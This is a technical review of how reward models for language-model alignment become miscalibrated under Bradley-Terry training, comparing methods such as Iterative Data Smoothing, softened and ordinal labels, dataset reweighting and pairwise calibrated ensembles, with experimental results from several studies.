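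Zhu and colleagues prove a theorem based on this example. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, they construct a three-answer problem in which the fully fitted model's loss on new comparisons has at least a 0.09 probability of exceeding the best possible loss by an arbitrarily large amount. This probability is the product of the chance that C appears in exactly one comparison (at least 0.36) and the chance that the result is wrong (at least 0.26). The risk approaches certainty as the number of rare answers grows. If ten inferior answers were each compared with A once, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one of them won.

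The problem disappears when every pair has enough comparisons, but real preference datasets rarely have nearly that many. Most answers appear in only a few pairs, so nearly all of them are like C. The example treats every answer as unrelated to the others, whereas a real reward model is a neural network that gives similar answers similar scores, so comparisons of other answers can hold C's score down. How much this helps depends on which answers the network has learned to treat as similar.

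### What one step of training does

Stopping early protects the ranking in this example. Suppose all three scores start out equal. The loss then has the same slope on every comparison, so each win raises an answer's score by a fixed amount and each loss lowers it by the same amount. After one step of gradient descent, an answer's score is proportional to

number of wins − number of losses

If A beats B in 731 of 1,000 comparisons and loses its only comparison with C, wins minus losses come to 461 for A, −462 for B and 1 for C. A gets the highest score, and C's score barely moves. But the probabilities are still wrong. If the step is just large enough to make the gap between A and B equal to 1, the gap between A and C is about 0.5, so the model gives A a 0.62 probability of beating C instead of 0.73. It also ranks C above B, although they are equally good.

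Further training corrects the gap between A and B long before C overtakes A. A rough calculation suggests that, with small steps, C takes about 80 times as long to overtake A as the gap takes to come within 5% of its true value. A developer who stops anywhere between those two points gets the right winner.

Scoring answers by wins minus losses favors those that appear often. Against opponents of equal quality, an answer that won 600 of 1,000 comparisons would score 200, while one that won 90 of 100 would score 80. One training step is therefore a safe start but does not give a good estimate, so Zhu and colleagues looked for a way to keep training without losing the protection.

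### Iterative Data Smoothing

Their method, Iterative Data Smoothing, changes the labels as well as the model. Each comparison starts with its observed label, which is 1 if people preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second. In every epoch, the researchers first train the model on the current labels. They then move each label part of the way towards the model's new prediction:

new y = (1 − b) × old y + b × p

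Here y is the label, p is the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer, and b sets the speed. The first epoch is ordinary training. From the second epoch on, the model trains on softened labels.

In the experiments with neural networks, b was 0.7. If people preferred the first answer and the model gives it a probability of 0.6 after one epoch, the label becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The loss is then lowest at a gap of 0.94 instead of at infinity. If the model gives the preferred answer a probability of only 0.3, the label becomes 0.51, and the comparison has almost no further influence. The method therefore discounts labels that contradict what the model has learned from other pairs, whether those labels are mistakes or rare but correct judgements.

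Frequently compared pairs keep more of their original signal because labels and predictions move towards each other, and many comparisons of the same two answers move the prediction faster. If each label moved ten times as fast as a single comparison moves the score gap, and each pair were treated separately, the prediction for A and C would settle at about 0.51 in favour of whichever answer won. The prediction for A and B would start at 0.5 and settle at about 0.72, close to the true 0.73.

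Zhu and colleagues also analyse a continuous-time version, which behaves differently in the long run. It has only one resting point, where the score gap is 0 and the label is 0.5, so the model is indifferent between all answers. Their equations use one label y for all the wins in a pair and 1 − y for all the losses. If the first answer won a share μ of the comparisons, the average label is

μy + (1 − μ)(1 − y)

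This is the formula given earlier for randomly flipped labels, with 1 − y as the share flipped. Unless the result was unanimous, the average is closer to 0.5 than y is. The prediction moves toward the average and y moves toward the prediction, so both approach 0.5 until no preference remains.

This outcome doesn't follow from the update rule alone. The rule keeps a separate label for each comparison, and training can settle whenever every label equals the model's prediction, whatever that prediction is. The result therefore depends on how fast the labels move relative to the scores, so developers still have to tune the method or stop training at the right time.

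The theorem on the continuous-time version therefore guarantees good predictions only after the scores have settled and before the labels have moved much. For example, if the scores have settled and b times the training time is 0.05, the prediction is within about 0.10 of the observed share. With b = 0.7, the labels have moved too far after a single epoch for the guarantee to be meaningful, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from the experiments.

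### Experiments with three sizes of reward model

Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on prompts and answers from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. They replaced the human labels with labels sampled from the preference probabilities of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the ground truth. The models began to overfit after one to two epochs of ordinary training, but with Iterative Data Smoothing the loss kept falling until it levelled off.

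Part of that steady decline came from the training procedure itself. The researchers found it helpful to return to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at the end of each epoch, because a bad set of labels could damage the model. This is a form of early stopping, used within a method meant to make longer training safe.

They then took the reward model with the lowest evaluation loss from each method and used it to train a 125-million-parameter policy. The policy's true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but continued to rise with the smoothed one. Since the ordinary model was also an early-stopped checkpoint, the softened labels seem to have provided a benefit that early stopping alone did not.

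The main plots report cross-entropy loss rather than accuracy and ECE separately, so they don't show which of the two got worse. The researchers could have measured calibration error directly, because the ground-truth model supplied the true probability for every pair. Test accuracy is a partial clue. It dropped significantly on the Helpful and Harmless data but not on a second dataset of summaries, so overfitting seems to have harmed rankings much less there. The policies trained on summaries still differed clearly in true reward, even though the reward models differed little in loss or accuracy.

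The researchers also designed a version that can converge to the true score gaps. It overfitted and did worse in preliminary experiments, so a method's behaviour in the limit may not predict well how it behaves over a few epochs.

### Two epochs, and sometimes three

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested the one-epoch rule directly. They built a harder successor to RewardBench in which a model must usually pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores about 25%. They also trained 120 reward models of their own. The average scores from their first comparison of epochs were:

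| Starting model | Training pairs | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch raised the score in four of the five rows, and a third did not raise it further in any row. With 1,865 prompts in six unequal categories, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, so the gains of 0.3 and 1.1 could easily be due to chance. The gains of 2.9 and 3.5 are more convincing.

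The effect of the number of epochs depends on the learning rate. At the highest rate, every extra epoch made the model worse, and even one epoch gave a lower score than at the two lower rates. Ziegler and colleagues used almost the same rate, 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, when they settled on one epoch. Their models and data were very different, but the one-epoch rule may partly reflect the larger training steps that were common at the time. This also fits the theory of early stopping, in which the relevant quantity is the number of steps multiplied by their size.

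Malik and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration. One category of their benchmark has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. Tripling all the gaps would leave the result unchanged, because the check only compares them with each other. A second epoch could therefore have improved the benchmark results in the table while making the probabilities worse calibrated.

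Training the reward model for three epochs instead of one had only a small effect on the resulting policies. At the highest learning rate, the three-epoch model scored 5.8 points lower than the one-epoch model on the benchmark, and its best-of-16 selections scored 48.0 instead of 51.5 on a set of standard tasks. But after reinforcement learning, the policies trained with the two models scored 60.2 and 60.7. These policy scores are for the best checkpoint across several training settings, and choosing the best one may have hidden errors in the scale of the rewards.

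### Softer labels from the start

Developers can also soften labels before training. With a label of t instead of 1, the loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted probability is also t. The best reward gap is log(t / (1 − t)), which is finite even when the model could fit every training label. Command A's developers used labels of 0.999 for their most trusted pairs and 0.5 for ties, so the best gaps were 6.9 and 0.

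Finite gaps can still be miscalibrated. The earlier model fits every training pair and ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly, with the same gap on each. Its ECE is about 0.30 if every training label is 0.999, 0.25 if every label is 0.95, and zero only if every label is 0.70. A single softened label for every pair is much like a temperature because the developer needs held-out data to find the right value.

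Labels that vary with the strength of people's preferences can carry more information. Some datasets record whether an answer was slightly better, better or significantly better. A common approach is to give each level a fixed label, such as 0.65 for the weakest preferences and 0.95 for the strongest. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that these numbers are arbitrary, and instead use ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories. The model learns how large the gap between two answers' scores must be to move from one preference level to the next.

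Ordinal labels don't stop the gaps from growing. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training pair in the correct category, multiplying all scores and boundaries by the same number greater than 1 lowers the loss. They penalize the size of the boundaries to prevent this.

They trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and an ordinal one from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and tested both on RewardBench. The ordinal model made 282 ranking errors, compared with 433 for the ordinary model, and the average score gap on those errors was 0.50 instead of 3.83. They describe the ordinal model as much better calibrated, but dividing all the ordinary model's scores by 7.6 would shrink its average gap just as much. They also trained for eight epochs, far beyond the usual limit, so the ordinary model was probably very overconfident. The drop in ranking errors is stronger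 evidence for ordinal labels, because rescaling scores can't change a ranking.

The gains varied across starting models and datasets. The best ordinal method had the highest RewardBench average in three of the six combinations, while fixed soft labels ranked first in one and last in two others.

It also matters which pairs get which labels. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, trained reward models on about 100,000 pairs for one epoch, with soft labels that reflected how clear each preference seemed to be. For comparison, they replaced the labels with the average for each group of pairs, or shuffled them among the pairs within each group. The results for Bradley-Terry models, averaged over three runs, were:

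| Soft labels | Change in accuracy from hard labels | Average score gap relative to hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to their pairs | 0.00 points | 90% |
| Group average | −0.09 points | 83% |
| Shuffled within groups | +0.07 points | 82% |

Averaging shrinks the gaps because the best gap rises more steeply as the label approaches 1. The best gaps for labels of 0.95 and 0.65 are 2.94 and 0.62, which average 1.78, while the best gap for two labels of 0.80 is only 1.39. Shuffling keeps the same set of labels but removes their connection to the pairs, so the model can't learn which pairs should have a large gap. Matched labels also produced the largest gaps of the three under the four other training objectives that Lin and colleagues tried.

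These smaller gaps would reduce the calibration error of an overconfident model. But Anthropic's helpfulness models were already close to calibrated after about one epoch, and shrinking the gaps of such a model by 10% to 18% would make it underconfident. Measuring accuracy would not reveal this problem, because accuracy would stay the same.

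## Mixed preference data: similar accuracy, different calibration

Developers often pool comparisons that people made for different purposes and train one reward model on all of them. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, studied how this affects calibration. They used five datasets: the helpful and harmless parts of Anthropic's public comparisons, assistant conversations (OASST1), answers based on web searches (WebGPT), and summaries. They trained each reward model for one epoch, starting from Pythia and LLaMA2 models that are small by current standards.

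LLaMA2-7B reward models trained separately on each dataset averaged 69.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.033 over the five test sets. A single model trained on the mixture was slightly more accurate, at 70.1%, but clearly worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.057. With the smaller Pythia models, mixing worsened both accuracy and calibration.

Conflict between the datasets may not be the only cause. The balanced mixture had about 40,000 pairs per dataset, but OASST1 and WebGPT each had fewer than 20,000. A single epoch therefore included most of those pairs at least twice, and repeated passes can raise calibration error even without conflict.

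### Reweighting the datasets

Zeng and colleagues describe each score as the sum of a reward that all the datasets share and a "drift" specific to one dataset. The training loss falls as the total score gap widens, so training can enlarge both parts. They call the resulting extreme scores over-rewarding, and designed a method called MORE (Multi-Objective Reward learning) to limit them. Each training step has four parts:

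1. Draw 16 pairs from each of the five datasets.
2. For each dataset, compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the final linear layer.
3. Find the weights λ that make the combined gradient as short as possible. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.
4. Multiply each dataset's loss by its weight, add the results and update the whole model.

The third part minimises

‖λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λ₅g₅‖²

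Suppose there are only two datasets, with gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1). Equal weights give a combined gradient of (1.5, 0.5), and a small step against it lowers the first dataset's loss nine times as fast as the second's. MORE instead chooses weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which give a combined gradient of (0.3, 0.9), and a small step against that lowers both losses at the same rate. If the gradients were (3, 0) and (−1, 0), the best weights would be 0.25 and 0.75. The combined gradient would then be zero, so the final layer would not change.

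MORE therefore favours changes that help every dataset and limits those that help one at another's expense. The paper's derivation applies the weights only to the drift, but the drift can't be observed, so the actual calculation uses the whole gradient.

The main results are averages over the helpful and harmless test pairs:

| Starting model | Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary mixing | 64.79% | 0.0177 |
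| Pythia-1.4B | MORE | 64.32% | 0.0109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Ordinary mixing | 66.61% | 0.0145 |
| Pythia-2.8B | MORE | 65.87% | 0.0078 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Ordinary mixing | 72.40% | 0.0284 |
| LLaMA2-7B | MORE | 72.32% | 0.0143 |

MORE cut ECE by 38% to 50%, and accuracy fell by less than one point. The absolute differences are small, however. Each test set has about 2,300 pairs, and even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.01 on a set that size. Both Pythia models had an ECE of about 0.01 when trained with MORE, and not much higher with ordinary training. The clearest improvement was for LLaMA2-7B on the harmless pairs, where ECE fell from 0.039 to 0.021. Over all five datasets, that model's ECE fell only from 0.057 to 0.046.

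The evidence that MORE works by preventing extreme scores is weaker. With LLaMA2-7B, the average size of the most extreme gaps on correctly ranked helpful pairs fell from 1.05 to 0.81. With Pythia-2.8B, it rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.64, even though ECE improved.

These gaps are also hard to reconcile with the reported ECE. For the ordinary Pythia-1.4B model, the extreme gaps on correctly ranked helpful pairs averaged 0.63, which corresponds to a probability of 0.65. The model ranked 65% of all helpful pairs correctly, so its typical confidence must have been well below its accuracy. That would make it underconfident by several percentage points, but its reported ECE is only 0.017. Perhaps the researchers calculated the two figures on different scales.

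### Did better calibration produce better policies?

Zeng and colleagues also argued that reward models with lower ECE produce better policies. They trained Alpaca-7B by rejection sampling, with four answers to each prompt. GPT-4 compared answers from the policy trained with MORE's scores to answers from the policy trained with ordinary scores. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers counted inconsistent verdicts as ties.

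| Reward model | MORE wins | Ties | MORE loses | Helpful perplexity, ordinary → MORE | Harmless perplexity, ordinary → MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 44% | 22% | 34% | 15.30 → 12.68 | 8.22 → 8.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 45% | 21% | 34% | 16.76 → 13.14 | 8.42 → 10.29 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 45% | 23% | 32% | 16.93 → 11.97 | 8.69 → 9.96 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a policy predicts a text, so lower is better. MORE had lower perplexity on helpfulness and higher perplexity on harmlessness in all three cases. GPT-4's verdicts favoured MORE each time, by 10 to 13 percentage points.

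These results don't show that lower calibration error caused the improvement. Best-of-four selection uses only the order of the answers to each prompt. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) shows this for any N. Rescaling the scores couldn't have changed the policy, so MORE must have changed how the reward model ranked Alpaca's answers.

The similar accuracy figures don't rule this out, because two models that each rank 72% of pairs correctly can disagree on up to 56% of them if they never make the same mistake. The test pairs also contained answers from other models, not from Alpaca. MORE's weights may have shifted the balance towards helpfulness, which would fit the perplexity results, but the experiment doesn't test this.

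Zeng and colleagues also compared LLaMA2-7B reward models trained on two to five datasets and found that those with lower ECE produced policies with higher win rates. But the training data changed along with the ECE, so more varied comparisons could have improved both the rankings and the calibration without one causing the other. They acknowledge that they tested only rejection sampling and that other training methods need further study.

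Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, ran a cleaner experiment that changed only the scale of the scores. People use a 0-to-100 rating scale in different ways. For each of 1,394 raters, Raj fitted a slope and an offset to convert the reward model's scores into that person's ratings, pulling estimates based on few ratings towards the average. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with either individual conversions or one conversion for everyone, as expected. But individual conversions reduced the cross-entropy loss on held-out pairs by 5.7%, with most of the gain coming from a minority of raters. Even the best single temperature is therefore a compromise between raters.

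### One score for people who disagree

People also disagree about which answer is better, and rescaling can't resolve that. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the labeller's identity and, in a mixture of datasets, the question the labeller had to answer, such as which reply was more helpful or which was less harmful.

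Bradley-Terry training with hidden context provably ranks answers by their average probability of beating the other answers. This is a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer any score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof. The derivative of the loss with respect to answer A's score is proportional to the average, over A's opponents, of the predicted minus the observed probability that A wins. At the minimum this is zero, so

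average predicted win probability of A = average observed win probability of A

The left-hand side rises with A's score, so an answer that wins more often on average gets a higher score. The equation also means that the fitted model is calibrated on average for each answer, although it can be wrong about every pair.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

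| Comparison | Share of people | Bradley-Terry probability |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A preferred to C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B preferred to C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The model's average win probabilities are correct, at 0.60 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.20 for C. But its predicted probability for each pair is off by about 0.18, and the ECE with ten bins is also about 0.18. The model also ranks B above A, although most people prefer A. More data wouldn't help, because this is the best fit to unlimited data. Temperature scaling couldn't put A ahead of B.

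Ranking B first is a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks B last, while 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, which critics say can reward blandness. Replacing each pair's votes with a majority label instead ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, which would put A first in this example. But every label would then be unanimous, so the score gaps would grow without limit.

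Even a perfectly calibrated reward model doesn't measure how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If including this information makes 80% of users worse off by one point and the other 20% better off by 50 points, the average benefit is 9.2 points, but only 20% of users prefer to see it. A calibrated reward model therefore assigns a probability of 0.2 to a user preferring the answer that includes the information, and a policy trained on that model learns to leave it out.

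They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. Except under unusual distributions, the two rankings agree if people's tastes vary independently and in the same way for every answer. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because the information matters far more to some people than to others.

Their experiment with Anthropic's data shows a practical drawback of mixing labels for different objectives. They tested how often a reward model preferred a harmful reply to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons preferred the harmful reply in 52.4% of cases, one trained only on harmlessness comparisons did so in 3.7%, and one trained on both did so in 25.1%. The combined model was 68.2% accurate on helpfulness pairs, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model,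 so the problem is hard to detect from this accuracy figure alone.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained models to predict a range of possible scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the low end of the range penalises those that one objective favours and the other opposes. In one version of the method, this ranking cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness pairs at 66.2%.

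*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several labels per pair and found substantial disagreement on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Most of the disagreement came from differences in taste or ambiguous prompts, not labelling errors.

They then tested whether small score gaps could identify the contested pairs. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen uncontested one, so 0.5 is chance. On MultiPref, the first dataset, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.458, and one trained on every individual label scored 0.438. A model that predicted a mean and a variance for each answer's score reached 0.615. Its accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 66.3% for the majority-label Bradley-Terry model.

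Training on every label lowered the Bradley-Terry model's average confidence on pairs that people agreed about from 0.79 to 0.67, but it didn't help the model tell contested pairs from clear ones. A reward model could therefore have a low ECE and still be of little use for finding answers that divide people.

### When a comparison measures something else

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, found a larger distortion in a different setting. They trained a language model to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a cube. The model assigned a probability to each of 12 outcomes, such as the cube reaching its target or falling off the table. On new layouts, its estimates of accident risk were off by only 2.4 percentage points.

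They then continued training the model on comparisons in which a judge saw the actual outcome and chose the closer of two candidate outcomes. The Bradley-Terry loss used the model's outcome probabilities as the candidates' strengths. This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes that never occurred under the given conditions.

The problem arises even though the judge made no mistakes, because an outcome can win comparisons without ever happening. Suppose a cube stops on the left 50% of the time, on the right 50% of the time, and never in the middle. The middle beats the left whenever the cube stops on the right, and beats the right whenever it stops on the left. All three outcomes therefore win half of their comparisons, so Bradley-Terry training gives each a probability of one third.

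More comparisons don't remove this error. Before training, Shi and colleagues calculated that the best Bradley-Terry fit would put 37.9 percentage points of probability on outcomes that never occurred. The trained models put 33 points on these outcomes after 16 comparisons per condition, and 38 to 43 points after 64 or more. A loss that accounted for how the judge chose kept the figure below 1.5 points with the same comparisons.

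The most likely outcome usually stayed the same, but ECE for the accident risk rose from 0.015 to between 0.077 and 0.095. With the original risk threshold, the robot wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold removed the resulting loss, but this required the true outcome frequencies, which the comparisons were meant to replace.

This experiment shows that a Bradley-Terry score measures success in comparisons, which depends on the question and the opponents. Shi and colleagues mostly drew candidates from the model's own predictions, and in 107 of 153 conditions the best fit ranked outcomes differently from the ordinary Borda count. The experiment doesn't show that reward models misjudge preferences, because the researchers interpreted the scores as frequencies of events. They tested one language model on one simulated task, so the size of the effect elsewhere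 is unknown.

### Letting reward models disagree

A model can avoid forcing preferences onto a single scale by directly predicting the share of people who prefer each answer in a pair. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes a language model judge that does this without the Bradley-Terry assumption. Such a judge could represent all three shares in the example with answers A, B and C. But it only compares answers in pairs, so a developer who needs a reward for a single answer would have to choose what to compare it with.

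The pairwise calibrated ensembles of Halpern and colleagues, published at NeurIPS 2025, still score each answer individually but use several reward models. Each model votes for the answer it scores higher, and the share of votes for an answer should match the share of people who prefer it. In the earlier example, a model that ranks A, B, C with a weight of 0.6 and another that ranks B, C, A with a weight of 0.4 would reproduce every share exactly. The votes depend only on the sign of each model's score gap, so either model could be extremely overconfident without affecting the ensemble's probabilities.

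Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed average squared error. For example, the votes of k randomly chosen people have an average squared error of at most 1/(4k), so 25 reward models that matched those people's preferences would keep the error to at most 0.01, or a typical miss of ten percentage points.

Finding the right models is harder because developers don't know each person's full preferences. The researchers train the first model on the observed vote shares and each later one on the remaining error. If 75% of people prefer A and the current ensemble gives A all its votes, the remaining error is −0.25, which pushes the next model towards B. After adding each model, they refit all the weights.

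They trained up to eight models per dataset, starting from an 8-billion-parameter language model. Calibration improved little beyond about six models. The models learned different preferences. On MultiPref, the correlation between two models' rankings ranged from −0.33 to 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

A developer can carry this variety over to the answers users see by training a separate policy with each reward model. The system can then pick a policy at random according to the weights, choose one that suits the user, or show answers from several. This costs more than training one policy, and Halpern and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer on highly contested topics.

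An ensemble can match the split of opinion on every pair of answers without matching people's choices among three or more. Suppose opinion is evenly split on every pair among answers A, B and C. Half of people might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so that nobody's favourite is B. The pairs would be split the same way if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, but then nobody's favourite would be A. An ensemble built on either pattern would be perfectly calibrated on pairs, but its policies could favour answers that nobody would choose first.

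## Released reward models compared: the more accurate are often better calibrated

Most of the experiments so far changed the training of a single reward model, and accuracy often rose while calibration got worse. Among finished models, however, the more accurate ones tend to be better calibrated.

Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry models on the public leaderboard of RewardBench 2. Each prompt has four answers, only one of them correct, so the researchers used the Plackett-Luce model to turn the four scores into four probabilities. They pooled the probabilities from all prompts into ten bins to calculate the expected calibration error (ECE). They left out the category in which prompts have several correct answers and two models whose outputs don't work as Bradley-Terry scores.

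Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. Rankings by ECE correlated strongly, but not perfectly, with leaderboard rankings. By category, the correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting answers that miss the question, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that a small slip can ruin a mathematical answer, which makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to correctness.

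Part of the association may be arithmetic. Suppose a model is always certain of its favourite among the four answers, and its accuracy is a. A quarter of its predictions are then 1, and these are too high by 1 − a. The other three quarters are 0, and these are too low by (1 − a)/3. The total is

ECE = (1/4)(1 − a) + (3/4)(1 − a)/3 = (1 − a)/2

If two models are equally confident, the one with 60% accuracy can have an ECE of 0.20 and the one with 90% accuracy an ECE of 0.05. When confidence is very low, the more accurate model has the higher ECE. A model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to its top answer and 0.2 to each of the others has an ECE of 0.10 if it is right 60% of the time, and 0.25 if it is right 90% of the time. The leaderboard's association between higher accuracy and better calibration therefore suggests that many of the models are overconfident, or that confidence rises roughly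 in step with accuracy across models.

### New designs and new starting points

*RewardUQ* compared four ways of adding uncertainty estimates to a reward model. One put 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, and another trained eight sets of LoRA weights. The third took its rewards from a policy trained with DPO and randomly switched off parts of the network to see how much the rewards varied. The fourth used a single linear layer with a Bayesian estimate of its weights. All four were trained for one epoch on datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs.

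No design was consistently best, but model size and starting point mattered most. The researchers started either from Qwen 3, a family of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from smaller Qwen 3 models that another team had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Starting from the reward models gave higher accuracy on RewardBench and more pairs ranked both correctly and confidently. This helped most when the language model stayed frozen, because the added layers then depended entirely on what that model had already learned.

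ECE mostly stayed below 0.10, whatever the design. However, the researchers had discarded any training settings with an ECE above 0.05 on their validation data, which weakens this as evidence of good calibration. The comparison shows that a developer can gain accuracy from a better starting point without a large loss of calibration, but not how badly calibrated these designs would be if the developer chose settings by accuracy alone.

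Larger models brought diminishing returns on the framework's ranking score. The researchers attributed this to overconfidence, meaning that larger models too often gave two answers non-overlapping score ranges in the wrong order. This differs from giving extreme preference probabilities. On the ordinary reliability diagrams, it was the smaller models that were slightly overconfident in the few cases where they were sure.

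*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a much larger improvement in both measures. Its reward model reads an answer and gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. The preference probability is the chance that a rating drawn for one answer is higher than a rating drawn for the other:

P(A preferred to B) = Σₛ P(A is rated s) × P(B is rated below s)

A second version also trains on labels that mark each answer as good, normal or bad, which push its ratings towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. The researchers tested both versions on RewardBench against a baseline labelled Qwen-2.5-32B, presumably the language model before any reward training. The last column shows the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals a model's average confidence if it is overconfident in every bin.

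| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.56% | 0.267 | 96.3% |
| Trained on preference pairs | 81.04% | 0.106 | 91.7% |
| Trained on pairs and quality labels | 90.90% | 0.052 | 96.1% |

If that assumption holds, the final model is almost exactly as confident as the baseline. Its ECE is lower because it is right more often, as in the example of the models that are always certain.

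These figures also don't measure preference accuracy in the usual sense. The researchers grouped the ratings into the three quality levels before calculating ECE, so the accuracy is probably the share of answers placed at the right level. Adding quality labels improved calibration on the three levels but lowered accuracy on ordinary RewardBench pairs from 91.3% to 88.9%. On two other benchmarks the labels raised accuracy by about a point. The researchers blame the uneven results on errors in labels that came mostly from an AI model.

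Training still rewards extreme predictions when ratings are limited to nine levels. The loss on a pair keeps falling as the model puts more probability on a rating of 9 for the chosen answer and a rating of 1 for the rejected one. The scores are bounded, unlike Bradley-Terry scores, but the preference probability can still approach 1.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained reward models without any preference pairs. They took public conversations with chatbots and used a language model to judge from each user's next message how satisfied the user was. This gave about 186,000 answers with one of four satisfaction levels. The trained model's score is the expected level, a number from 1 to 4, so the difference between two scores isn't a log-odds and needs converting into a probability. On a benchmark called RM-Bench, the researchers fitted

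confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × score gap + b)))

on half of the data and tested it on the other half. The ECE was 0.028, compared with 0.088 for ArmoRM, an established reward model with 8 billion parameters.

Choosing a and b corrects the overall scale before the test begins. The low ECE therefore shows that a logistic curve fits the rise in accuracy with the score gap well, but not that a developer could trust the model's probabilities without labelled data. Filtering by the gap still improved accuracy. When Peng and colleagues kept only the half of the pairs with gaps above about 0.2, accuracy rose to 87%, from 77% or 78% on all pairs, depending on model size.

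The better-calibrated model was more accurate on one benchmark but less accurate on another. The larger WildReward model scored 78.4% to ArmoRM's 71.5% on the RM-Bench pairs used for the calibration test, but 86.0% to ArmoRM's 90.4% on RewardBench.

### Differences between models and changes within a run

Accuracy and calibration can still trade off during training, even if the more accurate released models are often better calibrated. Released models differ in size, training data and starting point, and improving any of these can help both accuracy and calibration. A better language model separates clear cases from contested ones more reliably, so more of its confident predictions are right. Training on more human comparisons reduces the error in the learned weights. An extra pass through the same pairs, by contrast, widens the score gaps without adding information.

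In the adversarial experiments of Cheng and colleagues, every updated reward model was more accurate but worse calibrated than the base model. Across all nine reward models, however, including the one trained on the full dataset to evaluate policies, the correlation between accuracy and ECE is about −0.6, so the more accurate models were generally better calibrated. Without the evaluation model, the correlation is still about −0.4. A reader who saw only each model's accuracy and ECE might conclude that accuracy and calibration improve together, and miss how much a second pass had damaged the base model's calibration.

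Leaderboards also usually show only one checkpoint per training run. Developers have often stopped training after one or two epochs, or chosen the checkpoint for its accuracy, so badly overtrained versions don't appear. Testing for a trade-off would require the accuracy and ECE of several checkpoints from each run, which none of these comparisons provides.

### Clean labels and everyday preferences

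Benchmark labels are also cleaner than most human preferences. Many RewardBench pairs set working code against code with a bug, or a proper refusal against a harmful answer, and people checked the labels by hand. Everyday comparisons are much more contested. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, includes 16,038 pairs on which users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, had voted. Accuracy figures collected by Peng and colleagues show how much the choice of labels matters:

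| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE human votes |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4% | 60.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 27B | 94.3% | 63.6% |
| INF-ORM 70B | 95.1% | 64.2% |
| WildReward 8B | 86.0% | 62.5% |

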